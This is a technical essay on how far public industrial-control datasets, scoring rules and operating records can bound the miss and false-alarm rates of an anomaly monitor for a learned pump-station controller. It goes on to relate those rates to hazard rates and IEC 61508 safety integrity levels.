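A simulator produces only the faults its builders thought of, so recordings from real plants would be a better test of a monitor. Plant owners are often reluctant to share them, partly out of concern for security and their customers' privacy. Researchers have instead built small plants, attacked them and published the recordings. They now test most industrial anomaly detectors on a handful of these data sets.

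### Four public data sets

The SWaT dataset comes from a small water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the six-stage plant continuously for eleven days and recorded its 51 sensors and actuators every second. The first seven days had no attacks, and the researchers attacked the plant 36 times over the last four. In one attack, they replaced a tank's level reading with a higher one. The controller responded as if there were too much water and kept a pump running while the tank drained.

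WADI comes from a water distribution plant next to SWaT. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 14 days of normal operation followed by two days with 15 attacks. For *HAI Dataset*, South Korean researchers connected a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig through a simulator of power generation. They have released four versions of the dataset since 2020. The 2017 BATADAL competition used a simulated water network instead of a physical plant. In *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018) describe the network, which has 429 pipes and seven tanks and is based on a real medium-sized system. Contestants received hourly readings.

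SWaT, WADI, BATADAL and HAI all used conventional controllers. In the first three, programmable logic controllers follow written rules, such as starting a pump when a tank falls below a set level. *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the HAI rigs as using industrial control systems with standard feedback loops. A monitor evaluated only on these data has therefore not been tested on a learned controller.

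The last column of the table gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for a monitor that the engineers froze beforehand and that catches every attack. This is the smallest upper limit that this method can give for any monitor from the same data.

| Data set | Normal operation | Recording with attacks | Separate attacks | Lowest limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | 7 days | 4 days | 36 | 8.0% |
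| WADI | 14 days | 2 days | 15 | 18% |
| HAI (2022 version) | 12 days | 4 days | 58 | 5.0% |
| BATADAL | 1 year | About 6 months, plus a test recording | 7 for training, 7 for the test | 35% |

### What 36 attacks could prove

SWaT has hundreds of thousands of readings, but its limit of 8.0% is calculated from 36 attacks. SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 41, which would lower the limit to 7.0%. There are far fewer examples of particular kinds of attack. Only four of the 36 struck several points in several stages of the plant, and a monitor that detected all four could still miss 53% of such attacks.

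The 8.0% limit assumes that the attacks are independent. Goh and colleagues launched some of them ten minutes apart, and *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the plant took a long time to return to its normal cycle after an attack. A monitor may therefore detect an attack because the plant is still disturbed from the previous one. If the 36 attacks had an effective sample size of 20, the limit would rise to 14%.

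The more serious problem is that a research team designed the attacks, and the limit applies only to future episodes from the same source as the recorded ones. Goh and colleagues call the number of possible attack scenarios infinite. They chose to aim 26 of their 36 attacks at a single point in a single stage, and nobody knows what the proportion would be among real attacks. Suppose a monitor catches all attacks of that kind and half of the others. It would miss 14% of attacks in the researchers' mix, but 50% of attacks by an intruder who always tampers with several points. Recording more attacks in the same mix would make the 14% estimate more precise but would not narrow this gap.

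Detection results on HAI depend heavily on the attacks its designers choose. The team made the attacks more sophisticated in the 2022 version, and *HAI Dataset* estimates from the scores of its baseline detectors that they were about four times as hard to detect as those of the year before. An operator can't tell which version is closer to what will happen at a real plant. Taormina and colleagues likewise warn that different attacks would probably have changed their results.

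Researchers removed or avoided some natural disturbances at the test plants. SUTD excluded readings from WADI's normal data because the plant had been unstable for certain periods. During a further run in 2023, the operators set the flow at one tank to zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor. These choices make sense for producing clean training data, but a pump company needs its monitor to handle unstable plants and faulty sensors. Recordings from working sites, by contrast, can lack serious failures. One public data set from a factory production line contains none, so its users treat changes between production modes as anomalies.

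In the attacks on these plants, someone falsified a reading or overrode a command. A learned controller can also choose a bad command when every reading is accurate and nobody has interfered. None of the four data sets contains an example of that kind of failure.

### Scoring rules that flatter the detector

Researchers usually report results on these data sets as F1 scores rather than miss rates per attack. An F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of abnormal readings that the detector flags). For years, many researchers also used point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them.

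In 2022 Siwon Kim and colleagues showed that point-adjusted F1 is misleading. According to *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), they found that random scores got a higher point-adjusted F1 than every state-of-the-art model on both SWaT and WADI.

*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives the length of SWaT's test recording as 449,920 seconds, 12.1% of them under attack. With 36 attacks, the average attack lasts about 25 minutes. A detector that flags 1% of seconds at random will almost certainly flag at least one second of an attack that long, so under point adjustment it gets credit for nearly all 54,600 attack seconds. It also flags about 4,000 normal seconds. Its precision is then 93%, its recall is close to 100%, and its F1 score is 0.97, compared with 0.02 without point adjustment.

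Counting an attack as caught after a single timely alarm is reasonable, since an operator needs only one. The mistake is to count attacks as whole events but normal operation by the second. If normal operation is also divided into 25-minute stretches, the random detector raises a false alarm in nearly all of them, which shows that it is worthless.

BATADAL's scoring had a different weakness, a bias toward raising alarms. The score was the average of a speed mark and an accuracy mark, and a detector that always raises an alarm gets 0.75. That would have beaten the last of the seven teams (0.534) and come close to the sixth (0.773). Taormina and colleagues acknowledge the bias and explain that they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. The winning team scored 0.970 and detected all seven test attacks, which still leaves a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of 35% on its miss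 rate. It also had the hydraulic model that generated the data, an advantage no real utility would have.

Newer scoring rules are better, but they don't solve the problem of selection. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) used random detectors to test the rules that have replaced point adjustment, on six other benchmarks. With a single attempt, a random detector rarely came within 10% of the best real one under any of the rules. When Lyu kept the best of three random attempts, the random detector came that close on at least a quarter of the data series under one popular score, affiliation-F1. With the best of 41 attempts, it did so on 98%. This is the same effect as in the finite-list bound. Scores based on precision and recall hardly changed, with one exception.

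The labels are also imperfect. *PaAno* (2026) cites work showing that some readings labelled as anomalies in common benchmarks are indistinguishable from normal ones. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) strongly advises against point-adjusted F1 but finds that researchers have not agreed on a replacement.

### Thresholds that fail within days

A monitor's false-alarm rate should be easy to control, since normal data are plentiful. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five published detectors. Each detector predicts sensor readings, reconstructs them, or checks them against a model of the process, and outputs the errors, called residuals. The researchers combined the residuals into one score for how unusual they are compared with those from normal training data. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores,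 so about 1% of normal readings should exceed it.

On SWaT, 78% to 80% of the normal readings in the test recording exceeded the alarm threshold for four of the five detectors. For the fifth, GeCo, 1.3% did. At the pump station, a false-alarm rate of 80% would mean about 7,000 false alarms a year.

Conformal calibration also sets a threshold by rank, and with this many readings it would have guaranteed a false-alarm rate close to 1%. That guarantee requires test readings to be exchangeable with calibration readings, and in SWaT they evidently were not, even though one recording directly followed the other. Some of the gap may come from overfitting, because the detectors were trained on the same normal data used to set the threshold. But one detector's scores on normal readings kept rising during the test recording until they were about 10,000 times their nominal level, which looks more like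 a change in the plant. Shi and colleagues did not identify a physical cause.

To address this, the researchers kept updating what counts as normal, using a window of the preceding 12 hours and pausing updates whenever alarms were frequent. On WADI, this raised one detector's AUC for ranking attack readings above normal ones from 0.45 to about 0.79. On SWaT, it lowered GeCo's AUC from 0.89 to 0.52. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours, long enough for an updating monitor to learn it as normal.

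Shi and colleagues got the best results by updating only where normal scores had drifted far from their training level. This raised the average AUC across all combinations of detector and plant to 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. However, their test for drift used the whole recording, so an operator could not have applied it while the plant was running. The test also worked poorly on another set of short chemical batch processes, where results improved on only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected for updating.

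In one case, a moving threshold cut the false-alarm rate of a detector called NSIBF on SWaT from about 80% to 3.3%, while the detector still flagged 71% of attack readings. At the pump station, false alarms in 3.3% of hours would still amount to about 290 a year.

HAI was more stable, but the false alarm rate still missed its target. With the researchers' score, a threshold set for 0.5% false alarms produced 2.2%. An older scoring rule produced 0.51% but detected 38% of attack readings, compared with 72% for the researchers' score. Comparing the two only on how well they rank attacks would have favoured the researchers' score and missed its excess false alarms.

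### Other plants and other attacks

The same five detectors also rank differently from plant to plant. The next table gives the AUC that Shi and colleagues measured for each before any updating. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| TranAD | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| NSIBF | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
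| GeCo | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

TranAD ranks attacks best on HAI but does worse than chance on SWaT, even though it was trained on normal data from each plant. A water company that chose it for its HAI results could find that it detects attacks poorly. NSIBF is the most consistent of the five detectors, but three plants are a small sample for predicting performance at a fourth.

Part of the reason may be that the attacks differ in kind. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, cut the recordings into short windows and sorted the attack windows by how the signals behave. WADI's attacks mostly show repeating patterns, HAI's show slow drifts and oscillations, and SWaT's often show frozen readings. On SWaT, a classifier averaged an F1 of 85% when separating attack windows from normal ones, but only 38% when it also had to name the behaviour. The drop shows that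 a single overall score gives little information about performance on any one kind of attack, but not that the classifier would miss attacks, because naming the behaviour is a harder task.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested industrial intrusion detectors that learn from labelled attacks. Published detection rates for this kind of detector exceed 99%. They removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on it. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. The pump company would face the same risk if it trained its monitor on 60 old episodes and the learned controller then failed in a new way.

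Results on a public data set become weaker evidence as more detectors are tried on it. In the contest that Shin and colleagues ran on HAI in 2020, 311 teams submitted results for a test set with 45 attacks. If a single detector, fixed before the test, had caught all 45, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 6.4%. If that detector had instead been picked as the best of 311, the union bound would raise the limit to 18%. Teams could also submit up to three times a day and see their scores on 30% of the test data, which weakens the evidence further. Researchers have been tuning detectors on SWaT for much longer, and nobody has counted how many attempts they have made.

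### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor somehow keeps its error rates in service. Whether its alarms are worth acting on then depends on how common failures are. If $\pi$ is again the share of abnormal hours, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)\,a}.$$

The pump company has two abnormal hours in 8,760, so $\pi$ is 0.023%. If the monitor detects both and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 88 false alarms a year, and 2.2% of its alarms are real. Since it already misses nothing, only reducing false alarms can raise this share.

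| False-alarm rate per hour | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Normal hours without a false alarm needed to prove the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 2.2% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 19% | 2,995 |
| 0.023% | 2 | 50% | 13,100 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 70% | 30,000 |

The last column is for a frozen monitor at 95% confidence and treats the hours as independent, an assumption that favors the monitor. The company's 5,000 normal hours are enough for the second row but not the third. To show that at least half of the monitor's alarms will be real, the company would need a year and a half of operation without a false alarm.

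False alarms also tend to come in runs, so counting each run as one alarm better reflects the operators' work. If the 88 hours fall into 22 runs of four hours, the share of alarms that are real rises, but only to 8%.

Precision measured on a test plant does not predict precision at an operating site, because precision depends on the share of time that is abnormal. That share is about 530 times higher in SWaT's test recording than at the pump station. A monitor with no misses and a 1% false-alarm rate at both sites would have a precision of 93% on SWaT and 2.2% at the pump station.

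### How people respond to frequent alarms

At the pump station, the level switch takes over automatically after any alarm, including a false one, without anyone having to notice it. But someone has to decide when to return control to the learned controller, and someone can switch the monitor off.

A survey of anaesthetists cited by Umsonst and colleagues shows that people switch alarms off, often because of false alarms. But the survey included only people who had done so, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

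Industrial accidents provide evidence of a different problem, alarm overload. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before it. The pump monitor would raise about one alarm every four days, which would not overwhelm anyone by itself, but it could add to an overload if a storm set off many other alarms at the same station.

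Frequent false alarms do not always make people stop responding. In a 2009 study of collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found little sign that controllers had begun to ignore the alerts, although nearly half were false. This is weak reassurance for a monitor like the one at the pump station. Controllers can check an alert against the radar screen within seconds, but an operator at the pump station would have to look into some 45 alarms to find one real failure, and might need an hour for each.

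### Operating records

The most relevant evidence would be a log from a learned controller in service that records every alarm, whether it was later judged to be justified, and every failure the monitor missed. The public accounts of the systems at Meta, Google and K-water do not include such a log. DeepMind's account, for instance, does not report how often each safeguard around the cooling controller was triggered or how often that was justified. Nobody outside the companies can therefore use these accounts to calculate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for a monitor of a learned controller.

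The companies may well keep such logs internally, so the gap in the public record is not evidence that their monitors perform badly. The gap also extends beyond learned controllers. Taormina and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the lack of detailed information about real attacks on water utilities was a major limitation of their field, and suggested that utilities release anonymised records.

One station's log would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate fairly quickly, but it would add only two abnormal episodes a year. Thirty similar stations with the same frozen monitor could collect 60 a year, all from operation under the learned controller. The resulting limit on the missed-detection rate would be an average over the thirty stations, so it could mask poor performance at one of them. It would still be the first such limit based on naturally occurring failures.

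## From a monitor's error rate to the safety of the plant

The pump company cannot use a limit on the miss rate alone to predict how often harm will occur, because that also depends on how many abnormal episodes the station has and whether the fallback works after an alarm.

### The hazard rate

Safety engineers call the frequency of a specified dangerous event its hazard rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the usual formula for a protection system that acts only when something goes wrong: multiply the frequency of such events by the chance that the protection fails. The pump company can extend the formula to cover its fallback and its false alarms:

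$$h=d\,\big[m+(1-m)f\big]+a\,g.$$

Here $d$ is the number of abnormal episodes a year, $m$ the miss rate, and $f$ the chance that the fallback fails after a timely alarm. The last term is the number of false alarms a year, $a$, times the chance $g$ that an unnecessary takeover causes harm.

With two abnormal episodes a year and a miss rate of at most 4.9%, the company can expect at most 0.097 missed episodes a year, or about one every ten years ($1.1\times10^{-5}$ an hour).

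Late alarms count as misses. Suppose the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 recorded episodes, but in three of them it came too late for the level switch to refill the tank. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 12.4%, and the limit on the hazard rate rises to $2.8\times10^{-5}$ an hour.

Failures of the fallback add to the hazard rate. Each false alarm hands control of the pumps to the level switch, so the company gets about 88 trials of the switch a year. If the switch works every time, the upper limit on its failure probability $f$ is 3.3%. Together with the 4.9% limit on misses, this gives a hazard rate of up to $1.8\times10^{-5}$ an hour. The confidence drops to 90% because either limit may be wrong. The trials take place in normal operation, and a switch that works then may still fail when the tank is nearly empty.

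Unnecessary takeovers can cause as much harm as missed episodes. If one takeover in a thousand causes harm, 88 false alarms a year add 0.088 harmful events a year, almost as many as the missed episodes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the effect of alarm systems in general on risk depends on false alarms, missed alarms and operator training.

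The learned controller can also change $d$. If it causes four abnormal episodes a year instead of two and the miss rate stays the same, the hazard rate doubles.

### The bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the numerical bands for IEC 61511, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same upper limits for IEC 61508. The last three columns of the table apply the hourly bands to the pump company at 95% confidence, on the assumption that misses are the only source of harm.

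| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest miss rate allowed | Abnormal episodes needed, all caught | Years to record them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 4.4% | 67 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 0.44% | 683 | 340 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 0.044% | about 6,800 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 0.0044% | about 68,000 | 34,000 |

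At $1.1\times10^{-5}$ an hour, the monitor falls just outside level 1. It would reach level 1 if it detected the next seven abnormal episodes without a miss, but reaching level 2 would take about 340 years of operation.

The result also depends on which of the two measures the company uses. A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. Engineers use the failure rate per demand for functions that face at most one demand a year, and the hourly rate for functions that work continuously. The two scales agree at about one demand a year, since a 10% chance of failure once a year comes to $1.1\times10^{-5}$ an hour. The pump monitor faces two demands a year, which the standards call high-demand mode. According to Intertek (2026), engineers applying IEC 61508 use the hourly rate in this mode, but Lundteigen and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 allows either measure and gives no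 guidance on which to choose. A miss rate of 4.9% is well inside level 1 when measured per demand, so two engineers could rate the same monitor differently on the same 60 episodes.

A level applies to a whole safety function, not to one program within it. Ladkin and Littlewood note that such a function always includes hardware, because software alone cannot open a valve or start a pump. The allowance in the table therefore has to cover the sensors, the level switch and the pumps as well as the monitor.

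### What a clean record can prove

The 340-year figure does not depend on how the company divides its records. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that showing a failure rate below $10^{-6}$ an hour with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a failure, which is also about 340 years. In general, a record with no failures shows, with the same confidence, that the hazard rate is below roughly three divided by the length of the record. Thirty years without a missed episode give an upper bound of 0.1 a year.

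Two papers from 1993 made this the standard argument against proving very low failure rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. On average, one computer failing at that rate would run for more than a million years before it failed, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for about 114 years before the first failure.

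Finding and removing faults does not solve this problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rest take progressively longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six test programs. For one program, they estimated that engineers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

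Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. If the person starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure for a time $t_0$, the chance of a further time $t$ without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half. Similarly, a monitor that has caught 60 abnormal episodes has only about an even chance of catching all of the next 60.

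The pump company's target is far less strict than the one for aircraft. Butler and Finelli classify $10^{-6}$ per hour as moderate reliability and regard only rates below $10^{-7}$ as out of reach. The company has trouble at much higher rates because it has only one station. Thirty similar stations with the same frozen monitor would together record 683 abnormal episodes in about eleven years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object that others often cite their earlier paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They never set one, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The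 argument from testing time is therefore correct about what a plant's own records can prove, but it leaves open whether other evidence could fill the gap.

### Simulated episodes

If a simulator takes a minute to compute each abnormal episode, it can run all 683 in less than twelve hours. Butler and Finelli recognised that systems that receive inputs rarely could be tested this quickly. By their formula, a system with one input a month could pass even their aircraft-style test in 16 days, if a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second. They dismissed this case as irrelevant to flight control, but it is much closer to that of a monitor that receives two abnormal episodes a year.

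The difficulty is the gap between simulator and plant. Suppose that a share $s$ of real abnormal episodes are of kinds that the simulator cannot reproduce, and that the monitor may miss all of these. If its miss rate on the other kinds is at most $m_{\text{sim}}$, the real miss rate is at most

$$(1-s)\,m_{\text{sim}}+s.$$

To keep this below 0.44%, the simulator can fail to reproduce at most about one in 228 real abnormal episodes, even if the monitor never misses a simulated one. The company can check the simulator against its 60 recorded episodes, but even if it reproduces all of them, the upper limit on $s$ is again 4.9%. Validating the simulator this way takes as many real episodes as testing the monitor directly.

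Physical knowledge can justify more trust in a simulator than 60 comparisons can. The equations for flow in a pipe are well established, and engineers can measure the volume of a tank. Such knowledge does not help much in predicting which faults will occur and how often. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini add that, with cheap computing, the doubt now lies in the software that runs a test and decides whether each result was correct, rather than in the test's length. At the pump station, that software would have to decide which simulated episodes really needed the fallback.

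### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a monitor before they test it, such as how its supplier's earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a good track record adds less confidence than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ projects so far, and nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next project succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Assuming that the new project resembles the old ones, this is 92% after ten successes.

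In Bayesian inference, engineers state their beliefs as probabilities and update them with the test results. The answer depends on the starting beliefs, and few people can defend a probability for every possible miss rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, engineers state only some of their starting beliefs and assume the worst about the rest.

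Suppose the engineers are willing to say that the monitor never misses with probability $\theta$, and nothing more. They want to show that its miss rate is at most $p$. The least favourable assumption is that a monitor that does miss has a miss rate just above $p$, because a test is least likely to expose it. After $n$ episodes without a miss, the probability that the miss rate is at most $p$ is then at least

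$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For level 2, $p$ is 0.44%. If the engineers initially give the monitor a 50% chance of being perfect, the 60 recorded episodes raise the probability that it is good enough from 50% to 57%. To reach 95%, they must have been 94% sure of perfection before the test. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a 2013 version that combines evidence of fault-freeness with operating history as more practical than statistics alone. It can be, since engineers who are 90% sure in advance need 171 episodes instead of 683, but collecting those still takes 85 years. If they start at 50%, they need only 12 fewer episodes than with statistics alone.

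It is also hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure that a learned monitor never misses. A slowly wearing valve can produce readings that also occur in normal operation, so perfection may be impossible. If the engineers claimed instead that the monitor misses at most one episode in a thousand, they would need 221 episodes and would still have to explain why they were 90% sure. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good engineering practice is evidence that a program contains no faults, rather than evidence that it has a particular failure rate. The method therefore suits a simple switch better than a neural network.

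### When controller and monitor fail together

The formula for the hazard rate is correct if $m$ is the chance of a miss in the episodes that actually occur. It gives the wrong rate when engineers measure the miss rate on one set of episodes and multiply it by the frequency of another. The pump company risks doing this, because most of its 60 episodes predate the learned controller.

Shared sensors are the most obvious problem. Suppose the outlet pressure sensor sticks at a slightly high reading. The learned controller slows the pumps because the reading indicates sufficient pressure. The monitor uses the same reading, so it raises no alarm while customers lose their supply. The same fault causes the abnormal episode and hides it from the monitor. If 2% of abnormal episodes start this way, the hazard rate cannot fall below $4.6\times10^{-6}$ an hour, even if the monitor detects all the others.

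Shared training data have a similar effect. If the controller and the monitor both learned from the same seven months of data, the controller is most likely to fail in the season missing from those data, when the monitor is also least reliable. Suppose half of the controller's failures happen in that season, and the monitor misses 60% of them but only 2% of the others. The true miss rate is 31%, which at two controller failures a year gives 0.62 missed episodes a year. An engineer who tested the monitor only under familiar conditions would calculate 0.04.

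Separate sensors and separate data reduce the dependence but may not remove it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written independently tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

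Two programs can also share a dependence that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers had assured assessors that the software did not use satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Butler and Finelli show how much the assumption of independence can change a result. They consider three programs that vote on every output and run once a second, each with a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per run. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in $10^8$ hours. Without that assumption, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing long enough to find out whether failures are independent is impractical. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. Joint failures are then over 300 times as frequent as expected under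 independence, but a year of testing will probably reveal none.

The same problem arises when several monitors watch one component. If the underwater vehicle studied by Ruchkin and colleagues gets a blurred sonar image, its obstacle detector may miss an obstacle or report one that is not there, and its distance estimate is probably meaningless too. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore recommend modelling the dependence between monitors instead of multiplying their probabilities. At the pump station, three monitors that each miss 5% of abnormal episodes would all miss one in 8,000 if independent, but could all miss one in 20 if they read the same faulty sensor.

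### Limits that need no anomaly statistics

If a dangerous condition is easy to state, the company can prevent it without detecting anomalies. The level switch can check the tank continuously, without waiting for an alarm, and start the pumps whenever the level falls too low, regardless of what the learned controller commands.

A short calculation gives the level at which to set the switch. Suppose the outlet pipe can carry at most 300 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can supply more than that but take two minutes to reach full flow. The tank can lose at most 10 cubic metres in that time. If the switch acts while more than 10 cubic metres remain, with a margin for sensor error, the tank will not run dry. This holds for any learned controller and needs no record of past failures.

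*Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical avionics, recommends designing systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. A monitor's miss rate on faults that have never happened is such a quantity. Littlewood and Strigini likewise favour separate, simple subsystems for safety functions. They also warn that a proof applies to a description of the system, not to the system itself. For example, a burst main could drain the tank faster than the calculation allows.

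The switch can still break down, but engineers can estimate how often from tests of its parts. Lundteigen and colleagues use illustrative failure rates for a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve that add up to $4.1\times10^{-6}$ an hour. If engineers test the equipment every $\tau$ hours and repair any failed parts, the average chance that it fails on demand is about $4.1\times10^{-6}\times\tau/2$. With similar parts and a yearly test, the pump company's switch would fail on 1.8% of demands, which is below the 4.9% limit for the monitor. Monthly tests would lower this to 0.15%, or $3.4\times10^{-7}$ failures an hour at two demands a year. For level 2 at that demand rate, however, IEC 61511 requires equipment that still works after one part has failed, so a single switch would not be enough. More frequent testing can't improve the monitor in the same way, because its misses come from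 its design, not from wear.

A second barrier can further reduce how reliable the monitor must be. Lundteigen and colleagues describe a drum that collects gas before it goes to a flare. An electronic system opens the outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical element opens at a slightly higher pressure if the electronics fail. To keep the hazard rate below one in 10,000 years with two demands a year, the electronics may fail on at most 0.5% of demands. This implies that the mechanical element fails on 1% of demands, independently of the electronics. A 4.9% limit on a monitor's failure rate would be about ten times too high for the electronic part.

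Littlewood and John Rushby proved a related result for pairs in which the second system is so simple that it may contain no design faults. The chance that both fail on a given demand is at most the first system's failure rate times the probability that the second has any design fault. The two quantities can be multiplied because whether the second system has a design fault doesn't depend on how hard the demand is for the first. If the company estimates a 1% chance of a fault in the switch's logic, a 4.9% miss rate leads to at most $1.1\times10^{-7}$ undetected episodes an hour in which the switch fails because of a design fault. This bound excludes breakdowns of the switch's parts, and if the same evidence supports both estimates, the company has to allow for both being wrong.

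Physical limits do not protect against hazards that nobody can specify. Suppose the level switch handles nine in ten abnormal episodes, which leaves the monitor with 0.2 a year. Only six of the 60 recorded episodes are relevant to the monitor. Catching all six bounds its miss rate at 39%, so the proved hazard rate for the remaining episodes is $9.0\times10^{-6}$ an hour, hardly lower than before. The actual risk has probably fallen a lot, but thirty years of records are too few to prove a much lower rate for anything that depends on the monitor alone.

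### Bounding the controller's own cost

The company could also try to prove that the learned controller rarely causes trouble. Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, bound the controller's average cost instead of a monitor's error rate. Their data are $S$ recorded sequences of disturbances, such as the random changes in water demand over a day. The method assumes a known model of the plant, so a computer can calculate how any candidate controller would have performed on each sequence.

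As with monitors, $P$ is the prior distribution and $Q$ the posterior, here over controllers, and the engineers install one controller $\theta$ drawn from $Q$. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{cost}(\theta)\le\text{sample cost}(\theta)+\frac1\lambda\left[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}(\theta)+\ln\frac1\delta\right]+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8S}.$$

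The first logarithm measures how much more likely this controller is under $Q$ than under $P$. The engineers have to choose $\lambda$, which balances the two added terms, in advance. This bound covers the single controller that the company installs, unlike the PAC-Bayes monitor bounds that average over $Q$.

The method has the practical advantage of needing no abnormal episodes. The pump company could use its 5,000 normal hours as 208 daily sequences, if the days are independent. With a log ratio of 5, 95% confidence and the best $\lambda$, about 115, the added terms come to 0.14 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. This is useful for a cost such as average energy use. If the cost is instead 1 on any day with an unsafe episode and 0 otherwise, the bound allows an unsafe episode on 14% of days, or about 51 days a year. Even for a controller fixed beforehand, the engineers would still need about three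 million hours without an unsafe episode to show a rate below $10^{-6}$ an hour. Simulating that many hours may be feasible, but the result would again depend on the simulator.

The cap on cost also makes the bound less suitable for rare disasters. When a cost has no natural upper limit, Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues pass it through a function that levels off at $C$, so a catastrophe can be assigned almost the same cost as a serious fault.

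Their method guarantees stability without statistics. They build the controllers so that every setting of the weights keeps the system stable, provided that the plant model is correct and the plant is already stable, either on its own or under an existing controller. Stability here means that disturbances of limited total size cannot make the plant's state grow without limit, but the pressure could still fall below the minimum a hospital needs. The bound also covers only disturbances like those in the data, so it does not cover a jammed valve if none of the sequences includes one.

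Fewer abnormal episodes would reduce the hazard rate proportionally. But according to the consultancy Kenexis, IEC 61511 does not let a company assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. At that frequency, a miss rate of 4.9% would give a hazard rate of $4.9\times10^{-7}$ an hour, which is within the band for level 2. This result holds only if the miss rate applies to this controller's own failures, and at one failure every eleven years, the station would need almost 700 years to record 60 of them.

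## What standards and certification bodies have made of these bounds

An operator who wants official credit for a monitor must convince an assessor or regulator that the limits on its errors are meaningful. Aviation has the most developed public record of regulators examining generalisation bounds for this purpose, although its main examples are systems that recognise runways or other aircraft rather than control a plant.

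### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers normally trace each software requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its weights do not correspond to individual requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich company then developing autopilots based on neural networks, looked for a substitute. Their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, appeared in March 2020. EASA called it a first major step in defining "learning assurance", a development process for software whose behaviour comes from data.

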